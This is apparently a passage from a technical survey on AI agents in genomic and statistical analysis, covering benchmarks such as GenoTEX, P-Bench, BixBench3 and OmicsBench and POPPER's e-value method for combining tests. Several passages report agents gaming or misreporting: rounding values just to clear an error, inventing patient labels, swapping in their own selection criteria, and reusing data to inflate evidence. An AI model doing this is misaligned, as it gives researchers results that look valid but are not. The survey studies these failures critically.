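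Errors in the column that labels patients and controls are hard to spot from the final result. If an agent swaps the two groups, a two-sided p-value stays the same and only the direction of the effect reverses. If it mislabels people at random, real differences look smaller and may no longer be significant. A simple safeguard is to print the number of samples in each group beside the original sample descriptions.

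### Normalisation and batch effects

DESeq2, a standard program for differential expression, corrects for sequencing depth by estimating a size factor for each sample. It divides each gene's count in the sample by that gene's geometric mean across all samples, and the median of these ratios is the size factor. Suppose three genes have counts of 100, 50 and 30 in one sample and 200, 100 and 60 in another, while a fourth has counts of 10 and 200. Most of the counts doubled, so the two size factors differ twofold. After correction, the fourth gene's 20-fold difference is 10-fold.

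DESeq2 needs raw counts because it uses their size to estimate how noisy they are. A gene with 1,000 reads gives a more precise measurement than one with 10. If an agent supplies TPM values, DESeq2 rejects them because they are not whole numbers. An agent that is only trying to clear the error may round them, and DESeq2 then runs but estimates the noise incorrectly.

Batch effects are differences in the data that come from how or where a laboratory processed the samples. If a laboratory processes half the patient samples and half the control samples in March and the rest in June, the analyst can estimate the difference between the months and remove it. If it processes all the patient samples in March and all the control samples in June, no statistical method can separate the effect of the disease from the effect of the month, so the agent should reject the dataset.

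GenoTEX's guidelines look for hidden batches in the eigenvalues of the matrix XXᵀ, where X holds the expression data with one row per sample. Each eigenvalue measures how much variation lies along one pattern. A gap larger than 1/n between neighbouring eigenvalues, where n is the number of samples, suggests that the samples come from distinct groups. One of the corrections then transforms the data to

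X̃ = (δI + XXᵀ)^(−1/2) X,

where I is the identity matrix and δ is an estimated ratio of two sources of variation. This shrinks the strongest shared patterns. The statistician agent then fits a Lasso regression, which predicts the trait from all the genes but sets most of their coefficients to zero. The genes that remain are the answer. A gap can also come from real biology, such as a mixture of tumour and healthy tissue, and in that case the correction may remove part of the effect under study.

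To test the statistical step on its own, Liu and colleagues gave GenoAgent tables that the experts had already cleaned. They scored its gene lists by F₁ = 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the agent's genes that are in the reference list and R is the share of the reference genes that the agent found. GenoAgent with o1 scored 93.8% with batch correction and 67.7% without it. The reference lists come from the same guidelines, including the same correction, so the difference shows that correction greatly changes which genes the analysis selects. It does not show that the corrected list is closer to the biological truth.

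### GenoMAS

*GenoMAS* (Liu, Li and Wang, 2025) describes a successor to GenoAgent in which Claude Sonnet 4 writes the code, OpenAI's o3 plans and reviews, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answers biological questions. The guidelines are divided into short instructions called Action Units. After each one, the programming agent chooses whether to continue, revise its work, skip a step or go back. Going back restores the data and the agent's context to their earlier state, which helps when a mistake in the clinical labels shows up only several steps later.

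The table gives scores for the whole analysis, starting from raw files. "Completed" is the share of problems for which the code ran and saved a result, correct or not.

| System | Models | Completed | F₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenoAgent | o1 (2024) | 76.2% | 41.4% |
| GenoAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 86.1% | 43.6% |
| GenoMAS | Claude Sonnet 4, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 98.8% | 60.5% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 12.1% | 8.5% |
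| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) | 99.4% | 47.3% |
| Human experts | – | – | 71.6% |

Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, received the same guidelines. With the newer model it almost always finished, but its gene lists were still much less accurate than those GenoMAS produced with older models. Better models have therefore eliminated most of the crashes, but agents still make wrong decisions.

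GenoMAS scored 95.3% when it received expert-prepared tables, so most of its remaining errors arise during preparation. It scored 91.2% on gene data, well above GenoAgent, but only 32.6% on clinical data, about the same as GenoAgent. Liu and colleagues found a few recurring mistakes in the clinical labels. In one, an agent labeled treated patients with controlled blood pressure as healthy controls and compared them with treated patients whose blood pressure was uncontrolled. In others, it took the trait from a study of a different condition or confused it with another variable. Rarely, it invented the labels.

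GenoMAS's F₁ fell to 47.6% without the biological expert, 46.6% with only one round of review, and 25.0% without any code review. More review helped GenoAgent much less, raising its score from 39.0% to 41.4%. One possible reason is that GenoMAS's reviewer judges each version without seeing its own earlier verdicts, but the two systems also use different models.

The human score of 71.6% probably overstates how well a second expert would match the answer key, because it averages two experts' versions of each analysis and the key is a refined copy of one of them. If the chosen version scored 95%, the other would have scored about 48%. GenoMAS may therefore agree with the key about as well as a second expert would. A low score can also reflect a defensible choice that differs from the one in the key.

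### Choosing a test and checking its assumptions

GenoTEX prescribes the statistical method and requires a list of genes as output. A system like POPPER must instead choose a test that suits one particular hypothesis and compute a valid p-value. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu et al., 2026) measured this ability with P-Bench, a set of 425 tasks from economics, biology and medicine released in August 2026.

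Each task gives the agent a research question, a dataset and a description of the variables, but no method. In one task, the agent must test whether mutations in the gene PTEN are associated with metastasis in 2,396 colorectal tumours. The agent writes R code and returns a method, a p-value and a decision at the 5% significance level. The reference answers come from running the original researchers' analysis or a reconstruction of it, and specialists in statistics checked every task. The 222 tasks in the hard set need a carefully specified model or have faults deliberately added to the data, such as outliers.

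P-Bench has two scores. The first, called Raw, is the share of attempts that reach the right decision. The second, called Strict, also requires a p-value close to the reference. To compare p-values, it converts each one to

z(p) = Φ⁻¹(1 − p/2),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and allows a difference of less than 0.5. If the reference is p = 0.04, any answer between about 0.011 and 0.05 passes.

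| Model | Easy, Raw | Easy, Strict | Hard, Raw | Hard, Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 92.9% | 64.7% | 58.3% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 70.9% | 54.2% | 46.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B (2024) | 78.5% | 41.4% | 51.5% | 23.7% |
| Fisher-R1-14B (August 2026) | 87.4% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 33.0% |

Miao and colleagues made Fisher-R1-14B by training the Qwen model in the row above for hypothesis testing. On the hard tasks, GPT-5.4 reached the right decision only slightly more often than random guessing would, although P-Bench counts unreadable answers as wrong and a random guess is always readable. When GPT-5.4's decision was right, its p-value was close to the reference only about half the time.

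The Strict score is more relevant to POPPER, which uses the size of each p-value as a measure of evidence, but it can be too strict when p-values are tiny. An agent that reported 10⁻¹² when the reference was 10⁻¹⁰ would fail, although both values support the same conclusion. GPT-5.4 is also no longer OpenAI's best model, so these scores are better evidence of which mistakes agents make than of how often current agents make them.

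One task is to test whether a tumour's mutation burden (the number of mutations it carries) is associated with its purity (the share of cancer cells in the sample). A few tumours had extreme values. GPT-5.4 identified them but still fitted a linear regression, and reported a highly significant association. Fisher-R1 used Spearman's correlation, which replaces each value with its rank, and found no significant association.

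A small constructed example shows how this happens.

| Tumour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation burden | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 100 |
| Purity (%) | 60 | 50 | 70 | 40 | 65 | 45 | 55 | 90 |

The Pearson correlation is 0.77, and a linear regression gives a p-value of about 0.03. Without the last tumour, which has a burden of 100, the correlation is −0.21. Spearman's correlation uses ranks, so it counts that burden only as the highest of eight values. It is 0.19, with a p-value above 0.6. The extreme value may be real, but one tumour is not enough to establish a trend.

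GPT-5.4 failed here to act on what it had found. Many agents check assumptions, but this helps only if a failed check changes the analysis. An agent should also decide what to do about outliers before it sees either p-value.

The wrong test can also hide a real difference. In a simulated task that Miao and colleagues use for training, the delays on two servers include a few very long ones. A rank-based test gives p = 0.018, while a t-test, which compares averages, gives p = 0.071.

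For single-cell data, Ma, Song and colleagues (2026), in *PRAXIS*, warn against testing differential expression by running a Wilcoxon test, another rank-based method, on individual cells. Suppose a study has three patients and three controls, with 1,000 cells from each person. Cells from the same person resemble each other, but the test treats all 6,000 as independent and can return an extremely small p-value. A two-sided permutation test on people cannot give a p-value below 0.1, because there are only 20 ways to choose which three of the six people are labelled patients. The usual remedy is to add up each person's counts first and then compare people.

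An agent can run the correct regression and still report the wrong p-value, because the output includes one for every variable in the model. In another P-Bench task, the agent has to test whether telephone therapy reduced depression among older people in India three weeks after treatment. The correct answer is 0.876, the p-value for one combination of treatment and time. An agent that copied the p-value for time alone would not be reporting a test of the therapy's effect.

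### Stable answers and correct answers

Researchers sometimes run a model several times and trust answers that recur. *When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) tested this practice in March 2026 with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model had to select genes from the same table of DESeq2 results from a lung cancer study, ten times per prompt. The models could not run code.

All three were almost perfectly consistent but often wrong. The consistency is unsurprising because Riasat set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero.

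The simplest prompt asked for every gene with a false discovery rate of at most 5%, and no genes met that threshold. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 correctly returned an empty list, which Riasat scores as 1.00, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.00. Claude must have named genes that did not qualify, although Riasat describes the error as a failure to recover significant genes.

The next task was to list the genes between 5% and 10%, of which there were 35. The Jaccard overlap with the correct list was 0.47 for GPT-5.2, 0.28 for Gemini 3 and zero for Claude. Gemini's list appears to have included all 35 genes along with about 90 others. The table has 127 genes between 5% and 15%, and returning all of them would give a score of 0.28.

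In another task, Claude's ranked lists contained 20 gene identifiers per run that were not in the table. They had the right format, so a reader would not notice the error without checking. A program can catch it by testing whether each identifier appears in the input table.

Two of the other comparisons are less convincing. Riasat asked the models to pick the 20 most promising borderline genes by considering both effect size and statistical evidence, but scored their picks against a list ranked by adjusted p-value alone. GPT-5.2 may have scored low (0.14) partly because it followed the instructions. Riasat also reports that small changes in wording altered the choices, with Gemini's two lists overlapping by only 0.08. But the second prompt asked for a ranking based mainly on effect size, which is a different task, so we would expect the lists to differ.

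The study covers one table, which an execution agent would normally filter with a line of code. The main practical lesson is that a model should select genes by writing and running code, even when the table is short enough to read.

### Longer analyses

BixBench, a series of benchmarks for biological data analysis, originally set short tasks. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, August 2026) introduced much longer ones. Agents receive raw data from 20 published studies, 16 of which include gene-expression data, and have to reproduce 138 result files. The prompt specifies the methods, so the benchmark measures agents' ability to carry out an analysis but not to choose one.

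GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, reproducing 48% of the files on average across the tasks. Kimi K3 scored 47%, and GLM 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 46%. Claude Opus 5 scored 41%, partly because it formatted some files incorrectly on three tasks. An average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43. On tasks with more than 100 GB of data, the 13 models averaged 10%.

These scores may understate how often the results were scientifically acceptable. A file's score is the product of several measures and must reach 0.80 to pass. A table with 93% agreement on genes, all the right samples and a concordance of 0.85 in its values would score 0.79 and fail. Koch and colleagues chose the threshold after experts rated 25 files. The files that preserved the original meaning averaged 0.80, so some of them presumably scored below the threshold.

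Files one step from the raw data passed 30% of the time, files two steps away 44%, and files further away 24%. If errors simply accumulated, files one step away would have passed most often. Apparently, a later table can match the published one even when an earlier file does not.

*OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026), released in October, presents a similar benchmark of 97 tasks. These are divided into 662 smaller tasks, which agents receive one at a time in a continuous session. Claude Opus 5 had the best average score, 0.57 out of 1. Its score rose to 0.67 when it was told which answers were wrong and given up to two more attempts. Part of this gain may come from guessing, since agents tended to work through the options on multiple-choice questions.

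In OmicsBench, agents often replaced the stated criterion with one of their own. Some returned a fixed number of top genes for every group, and others tested only a list of candidate genes they had written themselves instead of the whole dataset. Testing only these candidates favours genes the model already knows. It also reduces the number of tests included in the multiple-testing correction, so the results look stronger than they are. POPPER's execution agent made a related substitution in its eQTL test of RAB39A.

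### Fixed code for standard steps

Loading a GEO file or translating probe codes is much the same from study to study, so an agent gains little by writing new code each time. GenoMAS has a library of functions for these steps and saves code that has passed review. Over the first 50 datasets of one session, it came to reuse saved code in about 65% of steps, which saved 58 minutes. Reuse also makes repaired errors less likely to return, though a mistake that passed review could spread to every later dataset.

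Fixed code is less suitable for steps that require judgment. On the expert-prepared GenoTEX tables, a fixed Lasso script ran successfully on 99.4% of problems but had an F₁ of only 14.0%, because it did not adjust for batches or other variables. Pham and Hy argue that evaluators should check the whole workflow, not just the final answer. Results on P-Bench support this, since many of GPT-5.4's correct decisions were based on p-values far from the reference values.

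### Checking identifiers

PRAXIS, a group of 13 agents for different kinds of biological computing, checks identifiers against public databases before an analysis can use them. To see how often a model gets them wrong, Ma and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 to write 80 case descriptions from memory. The identifiers were wrong in 13 of 30 drug cases and 3 of 10 cases about protein structures from electron microscopy. The ten cases about gene expression and related data had no errors, but the sample is small. A model that got 25% of such cases wrong would still have about a 6% chance of making no errors in ten.

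PRAXIS automatically repaired all 13 drug errors, mostly by searching for the drug's name and replacing the stored structure. A later check found 12 of the repairs acceptable and sent one for human review. For expression data, the same approach could confirm that a GEO accession number exists and that its record describes the right species and tissue. The second check is needed because a wrong number may belong to another real study.

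PRAXIS also stores 156 rules and 110 records of failed or unsuitable approaches, which its agents retrieve when planning a similar task. This is a sensible way to prevent known mistakes, such as counting each cell as a separate person in a statistical test, but it does not help with mistakes that nobody has recorded.

### Training on verified results

Miao and colleagues instead trained a model to make better statistical decisions. They generated 8,642 artificial tasks covering 27 methods, with different sample sizes and effects. A program simulated each dataset and ran the appropriate test to produce the correct answer without human work. They first trained the model on 3,851 analyses written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, then used reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model made eight attempts at a task, and training made it more likely to repeat the choices that earned an above-average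 reward.

The reward for a readable answer was

0.9 × exp(−|z(p̂) − z(p*)|) + 0.1 × c,

where p̂ is the reported p-value, p* is the correct one, c is 1 if the decision is right and 0 otherwise, and values of z above 5 count as 5. If the correct p-value is 0.01 and the model reports 0.04, the reward is about 0.63, although the decision is right. A reward for the decision alone would have given this answer full marks, and would also have rewarded lucky guesses.

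Both stages improved the smaller Fisher-R1-7B's Strict score on hard tasks, which rose from 13.2% to 14.3% with worked examples alone, 25.2% with reinforcement learning alone, and 30.6% with both. The larger version scored 33.0% and GPT-5.4 scored 30.5%, a difference too small to be reliable with 222 tasks. Performing about as well as GPT-5.4 is still impressive for a model with 14 billion parameters, which is small enough for a laboratory to run on its own computers. This is useful for patient data that cannot leave a hospital.

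Miao and colleagues also compared Fisher-R1-7B with the model it was trained from, using one attempt per task. Failures to complete the analysis fell from 185 to 36. Fisher-R1-7B solved 118 tasks that the original model had failed but failed about 30 that the original had solved, so the total solved rose from 124 to 212. Of Fisher-R1-7B's 213 failures, 78 came from a badly specified statistical model, including 29 with the wrong method, and 65 came from mishandling faults in the data, while none was purely an arithmetic error.

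Fisher-R1-7B met the Strict standard on 57.2% of tasks with clean data but only 23.1% of those with deliberate faults. Only 60 of the artificial training tasks had such faults, so training on more tasks like these may help. The faults in those 60 tasks included missing values and outliers, but not the mislabelled patients that cause many errors in GenoTEX.

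## Combining test results and deciding when to stop

POPPER needs a rule for combining up to five p-values into one verdict. The rule must stay valid even though POPPER uses the results so far to decide whether to run another test.

### Testing until something works

Five independent tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of producing at least one false positive. At the 10% level, the target error rate in most of POPPER's trials, the chance is 41% with five tests and 88% with 20. An agent that keeps testing until something is significant will almost certainly accept a false claim eventually, even though each test may be sound, because it stops after a success but continues after a failure.

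A simple remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error among the tests. An agent with a budget of five tests would accept the claim only if at least one gave a p-value of at most 0.02. This is valid, but it ignores evidence that accumulates across tests. Three independent tests with p-values of 0.05 are fairly strong evidence together, but none would pass.

### E-values

POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value, a non-negative number whose mean is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. We can think of an e-value as the payout from a one-dollar bet against the null. If the null is true, such bets do not make money on average, so turning one dollar into ten is evidence against it.

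The simplest bet pays $10 if p is at most 0.1 and nothing otherwise. Under the null, its mean payout is 0.1 × $10 = $1. *False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) notes that no other e-value is more powerful in general for a single test, but that this one is of little use to later studies. The bet loses the whole stake at p = 0.11 and pays no more at p = 0.0001 than at p = 0.1.

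POPPER uses a more gradual conversion, called a calibrator, which Huang and colleagues took from Vladimir Vovk and Ruodu Wang's *E-values* (2019):

e = κp^(κ−1), where κ is between 0 and 1.

If the null is true and the p-value is exact, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The mean of e is then

∫₀¹ κp^(κ−1) dp = [p^κ]₀¹ = 1.

Some valid tests are conservative and give larger p-values than this. Since e falls as p rises, their e-values have a mean below 1, which is also allowed.

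The figures in POPPER's published runs match κ = 0.5, which converts a p-value p into an e-value e = 1/(2√p). POPPER multiplies the e-values together and accepts the hypothesis when the product reaches 1/α, which is 10 for a target error rate α of 10%.

| p-value | e-value | Tests with this p-value needed to reach 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Never reaches 10 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | Never reaches 10 |
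| 0.10 | 1.58 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 2.24 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 5.00 | 2 |
| 0.0025 | 10.00 | 1 |

Three tests at p = 0.05 give a combined e-value of 11.2, so POPPER would accept a claim that the Bonferroni correction would not. But to accept a claim from one test alone, POPPER needs p = 0.0025, compared with 0.02 under Bonferroni.

A lower κ suits a search for one decisive result, while κ = 0.5 suits a search for several moderate ones. With κ = 0.1, one test would need only p = 0.006, but three tests at p = 0.05 would give a total of just 3.3, and a p-value of 1 would cut the total to a tenth instead of a half. Whoever runs the system has to choose κ before seeing the data.

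### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes that the main hypothesis is false, so the null of every sub-hypothesis is true by the implication condition. Let Eᵢ be the product of the first i e-values, with E₀ = 1.

1. **The total does not rise on average.** Before test i, the total Eᵢ₋₁ is already known. The expected new total is Eᵢ₋₁ multiplied by the mean of eᵢ, given everything seen so far. That mean is at most 1, so the expected new total is at most Eᵢ₋₁. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a supermartingale.
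2. **Stopping early does not change this.** Suppose POPPER stops after test τ. Imagine that it continues to the fifth test but multiplies by exactly 1 each time. The final product is still E_τ, and every factor, real or imaginary, has a mean of at most 1 given the past. The mean of E_τ is therefore at most 1. This is a simple case of Doob's optional stopping theorem.
3. **A large total is unlikely.** If E_τ reached 10 with a probability above 10%, its mean would be above 1, because it can never be negative to compensate. The probability is therefore at most 10%. This is Markov's inequality.

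The same argument works for any number of tests, not just five, so a false claim has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10, even if the agent keeps testing indefinitely.

The second step requires the decision to stop to depend only on what has already happened. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) defines a stopping time as one for which we can tell, at each moment, whether it has arrived. "Stop when the total reaches 10" meets this definition, but "stop just before the total falls" does not, because following it requires knowing the next result.

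Markov's inequality gives a loose bound on the error rate. With up to five independent tests and exact p-values, a false claim has about a 1.8% chance of reaching 10. POPPER's error rate on the IL-2 benchmark was 8.2%, which is within its 10% target but more than four times 1.8%. Some of its tests were probably invalid or overlapped with one another, but the bound was loose enough that the extra errors didn't push the rate above the target.

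### The ZAP70 run

Huang and colleagues published the totals for a run testing the hypothesis that ZAP70, a gene for an enzyme that relays signals from the T-cell receptor, regulates IL-2 production. The e-values below follow from the p-values with κ = 0.5.

| Round | Test | p-value | e-value | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether ZAP70's protein binds to proteins in the IL-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
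| 2 | Correlation with IL-2 pathway genes across GTEx tissues | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| 3 | Whether variants that affect ZAP70 expression also affect the IL-2 pathway | None | – | – |
| 4 | Whether rare variants in ZAP70 are associated with immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.78 |

The third test produced no p-value. If POPPER had ignored it, the final total would have been 2.67 × 23.1, or about 61.5. The published total is half of this, which fits only if POPPER assigned the failed test an e-value of 0.5, as though its p-value had been 1. This is an inference from the arithmetic, since the paper does not explain the figure and describes POPPER as just recording a failed test and moving on.

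The LCP2 run supports the inference. In its first round, the execution agent looked at an abbreviated list of genes and wrongly concluded that LCP2 and IL-2 were missing. It returned a p-value of 1 as the default for a test it could not run, and POPPER's total fell to 0.5. In a later round, the agent found 54 entries for LCP2 in the same table.

Giving failed tests an e-value of 0.5 is safe, because it cannot make a false claim more likely to pass. It also removes an agent's incentive to report a disappointing p-value as a failed test and try another. However, ordinary coding errors then count against true hypotheses. After one failure, a single further test needs a p-value of 0.000625, a quarter of the usual 0.0025, to bring the combined e-value to 10.

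No corresponding limit applies to how much one test can add. In the run on RAB39A, a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹³ from the wrong eQTL test became an e-value of about 943,000, and POPPER accepted the false hypothesis with a total e-value above one million. Wang and Ramdas warn that astronomically small p-values in genetics often come from a misspecified model, and a calibrator carries this error into the e-value.

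Capping each e-value at 5 could prevent a hypothesis from passing on one result alone. The guarantee would still hold, because lowering an e-value cannot raise its mean. With the cap, the RAB39A total would have been 5.4 after the third test. But the totals for ZAP70 and LCP2 would have been 6.25 and 2.0 at the point where POPPER accepted them, so the cap would delay or prevent the acceptance of some true hypotheses.

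### Fisher's combined test

The statistician Ronald Fisher developed an older way to combine p-values. For k tests, it calculates

X = −2(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₖ).

If every null hypothesis is true and the k tests are independent, Fisher's statistic X follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. Three p-values of 0.05 give X = 17.97 and a combined p-value of about 0.006. The combined e-value of 11.2 for the same results guarantees only an error rate of at most 1/11.2, or about 9%. Fisher's test is therefore much more sensitive when its conditions hold.

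One condition for using Fisher's test is that the number of tests does not depend on their results. Suppose an agent recalculates Fisher's test after each of five independent tests and stops when the combined p-value is 10% or less. The chance that it has accepted a false claim is 10% after one test, 15% after two, 18% after three, 20% after four and 22% after five. Repeated checking alone could therefore explain most of the 26% error rate that Huang and colleagues measured for this method on the IL-2 benchmark.

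An agent could avoid the problem by always running all five tests and combining them once at the end. This would work well when tests take little time and use separate data. POPPER's method is more useful when each test is expensive, as a laboratory experiment would be, because it can stop early.

### Likelihood ratios from a language model

A calibrator is a general tool, and it discards some information. A better e-value is often available if we know how likely the data are under both hypotheses. The likelihood ratio, P₁(x)/P₀(x), divides the probability of the data x under the alternative by their probability under the null. Its mean under the null is

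Σ P₀(x) × P₁(x)/P₀(x) = Σ P₁(x) = 1,

if both hypotheses allow the same outcomes.

Huang and colleagues tried using the language model to estimate both probabilities. The model was given the evidence, proposed two numbers, criticised them using a scoring rubric and revised them until it rated them rigorous. This procedure does not ensure that the mean ratio under the null is 1. Suppose the model gives a ratio of 8 to the most striking 20% of chance results and 0.5 to the rest. The mean is then 2, and after five independent tests the mean of the product is 32, so a product of 10 is no longer good evidence.

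In the developers' trials, the method was too strict on the IL-2 hypotheses and too lenient on the other two benchmarks. Jin reported in April 2025 that models were good at obtaining valid p-values but not at producing e-values directly. Newer models may estimate probabilities better, but their estimates, unlike p-values from a permutation test, have no known distribution under the null. The developers would therefore still have to check the estimates' error rate on cases with known answers.

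### Using the same data twice

The first step of the proof requires each e-value to have a mean of at most 1, *given all the data that POPPER has already used*. An e-value from a new dataset can meet this requirement. But if POPPER reuses a dataset, the data already largely determine the next p-value, even before anyone calculates it. When that p-value is small, its e-value is certain to be well above 1, so its mean is too, which violates the requirement.

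The extreme case is an agent that runs the same test twice and counts both results. The product of the two e-values is 1/(4p), and its mean under the null is ¼∫₀¹ dp/p, which is infinite, so the proof fails. The actual error rate depends on how many times the agent repeats the test.

| Times the agent counts one result | Largest p-value that passes | Type I error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0025 | 0.25% |
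| 2 | 0.025 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 0.0995 | 9.95% |
| 6 | 0.116 | 11.6% |
| 10 | 0.158 | 15.8% |

With κ = 0.5 and a budget of five tests, simple repetition would, by luck, stay just within the 10% target. This does not extend to an agent that uses earlier results to choose the next variation, as POPPER's design agent can.

All four tests in the GRAP2 run used the same GTEx table, and three of them were versions of one correlation between GRAP2 and IL-2. Those three had e-values of 2.84, 2.99 and 2.11, and the other had 1.17. POPPER multiplied all four e-values to get 20.9. Counting the correlation once would have given only 2.84.

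Averaging e-values is safer than multiplying them when tests share data. Wang and Ramdas explain that the average of several e-values is valid no matter how the tests depend on one another, whereas multiplication needs a condition like the one in the proof. To allow for early stopping, POPPER could divide the sum of the e-values by its full budget of five tests. The combined e-value for GRAP2 would then be 9.1/5, or 1.8, far below 10. Even this average would be valid only if the agent had chosen the tests without seeing results from the same table.

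A practical rule would be to average the test results within each dataset and multiply the averages across independent datasets. The ZAP70 run would do much better than the GRAP2 run under this rule, because its three p-values came from different kinds of data (protein interactions, tissue expression and rare variants).

Another common remedy is to split the data, for example by giving each test a different group of GTEx donors. Splitting works only if the tests then use different observations, so splitting by donor would not help with correlations across tissues. Those tests treat each tissue as one observation, and every group of donors would show nearly the same pattern across the same tissues.

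Huang and colleagues also assume that the model's training was independent of the data. This is doubtful for a public resource such as GTEx, which many published papers describe. If a paper reported a correlation that arose by chance in GTEx, a model trained on that paper might propose testing for it, and the same data would confirm it. Trials on shuffled data cannot reveal this problem, because shuffling removes the patterns the model learned from papers.

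### Many hypotheses at once

Limiting the error rate for each hypothesis does not prevent most accepted claims from being false when few proposals are true. If 50 of 1,000 proposed IL-2 regulators are real, an error rate of 10% and POPPER's power of 58% would result in 29 true claims and 95 false ones being accepted on average, so 77% of accepted claims would be false.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and warn against acting on accepted hypotheses as though they were true discoveries. They describe two remedies but leave evaluating them to future work. The stricter one applies the Bonferroni correction across hypotheses, which limits the chance of accepting even one false claim. For 1,000 hypotheses, it would raise the threshold from 10 to 10,000.

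The other is the e-BH procedure, which Wang and Ramdas adapted from the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to control the false discovery rate using e-values. Given K hypotheses, it works as follows:

1. Rank the final e-values from largest to smallest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least K/(kα).
3. Accept the top k hypotheses.

To prove the bound, suppose the procedure accepts R hypotheses. Each has an e-value of at least K/(αR), so 1/R is at most αe/K for an accepted hypothesis with e-value e. The share of accepted hypotheses that are false is the sum of 1/R over the false ones, which is at most α/K times the sum of the e-values of all false hypotheses, accepted or not. Each of those e-values has a mean of at most 1, so if K₀ hypotheses are false, the false discovery rate is at most αK₀/K, which is 9.5% in the example.

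This argument doesn't require the hypotheses to be independent of one another, which is useful for gene expression because an agent would test all 1,000 genes against the same IL-2 measurements. The ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg procedure has the same guarantee for independent p-values and for some kinds of positive dependence. For arbitrary dependence, it needs a correction factor of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, about 7.5 for 1,000 hypotheses.

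### What e-BH costs

The table shows the total that each accepted hypothesis needs when K is 1,000 and α is 10%. The last column gives the p-value needed in each of five tests to reach that total.

| Hypotheses accepted | Total needed by each | p-value needed in each of five tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.016 |
| 50 | 200 | 0.030 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.040 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.0995 |

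POPPER stops when a total reaches 10, so many accepted hypotheses will have totals not far above 10. If all 124 accepted claims in the example had totals between 10 and 80, e-BH would accept none of them. An agent that uses e-BH should keep testing promising hypotheses after their totals reach 10. The guarantee for each e-value allows this, but the extra tests need fresh data.

Wang and Ramdas show that analysts can recover some power if they know how an e-value behaves under the null. If each e-value is calculated from a single exact p-value with κ = 0.5, and α = 5%, they can multiply it by 6.32 before applying e-BH, or by 8.94 if the e-values are positively dependent. These factors do not apply directly to POPPER's totals, which are products of a varying number of e-values. Wang and Ramdas also note that e-BH is usually no more powerful than ordinary BH when all the e-values are calculated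 from p-values. Its advantages for POPPER are that it allows testing to stop at any time and remains valid when hypotheses are dependent.

K must count every hypothesis the agent tested, even if the agent reports only the best. An agent that tests 1,000 genes and submits the top 20 must still use K = 1,000. The agent can leave out ideas it discarded before looking at any data, so a good filter at the proposal stage makes the later thresholds easier to meet.

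The procedure tolerates small errors in the e-values. If their means under the null are up to 5% too high, the limit on the false discovery rate rises by at most 5%, for example from 10% to 10.5%. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) describes a related relaxation, in which some means can exceed 1 as long as the means for all the false hypotheses add up to no more than K. Neither result helps with a repeated test, because its e-value can have an infinite mean.

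The e-BH procedure also cannot detect an invalid test. If ZAP70, LCP2, GRAP2 and RAB39A came from a search of 1,000 genes in which no other total reached 10, e-BH would accept only RAB39A, the false hypothesis with a total of one million. It would not accept the other three, whose totals are between 20.9 and 30.8.

### Newer sequential methods

Researchers have since applied similar methods to other questions about AI agents. *E-valuator* (2025) uses sequential hypothesis testing to improve the reliability of verifiers that judge agents' work, and is available as a Python package. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses e-values for audits in which the auditor can choose new cases based on earlier results and stop at any point.

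This kind of audit would suit POPPER itself. To test the null hypothesis that it accepts at most 10% of false claims, we could give it one known false claim at a time, multiplying a running total by 2 whenever it accepts one and by 8/9 whenever it does not. If the true error rate is 10%, the mean multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, and a lower rate gives a lower mean. The total is therefore a valid e-value as long as the null holds for each new claim given the earlier ones.

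Without its relevance checker, POPPER accepted about 17 of 50 false IL-2 claims. Those 17 acceptances and 33 refusals give a total of about 2,700, which is very strong evidence that the error rate exceeded 10%. With the checker, it accepted about four, which would give a total of 0.07 and so no evidence that the rate exceeded 10%. The auditor could have stopped the first trial as soon as the total reached a threshold set in advance.

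## Measuring a pipeline's error rate and power

The proof that POPPER accepts at most 10% of false claims relies on conditions that its agents may not meet, so an evaluator has to measure the real error rate. The evaluator can give the pipeline claims with known answers and count how many false and how many true ones it accepts. P-Bench, the benchmark from Miao and colleagues, can't replace this test because it scores single p-values, not the verdict a pipeline reaches after choosing and combining several tests. The difficult part of this test is finding false claims that resemble the ones an agent would propose in practice.

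### POPPER's test cases

Huang and colleagues built a benchmark called TargetVal from the 22 tables and 85 million records that POPPER uses for gene hypotheses. Every claim has the form "Gene A regulates phenotype B", where B is the production of IL-2 or interferon-gamma. Only 20 of the claims are true, and they come from genome-wide CRISPR screens in human T cells that Ralf Schmidt and colleagues published in 2022. Huang and colleagues describe these reference answers as approximate.

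For the 50 false claims, called permuted nulls, columns of the data were shuffled so that each expression value sits beside a random gene and tissue. According to Jin, POPPER tests these claims on the shuffled database and the true claims on the original one.

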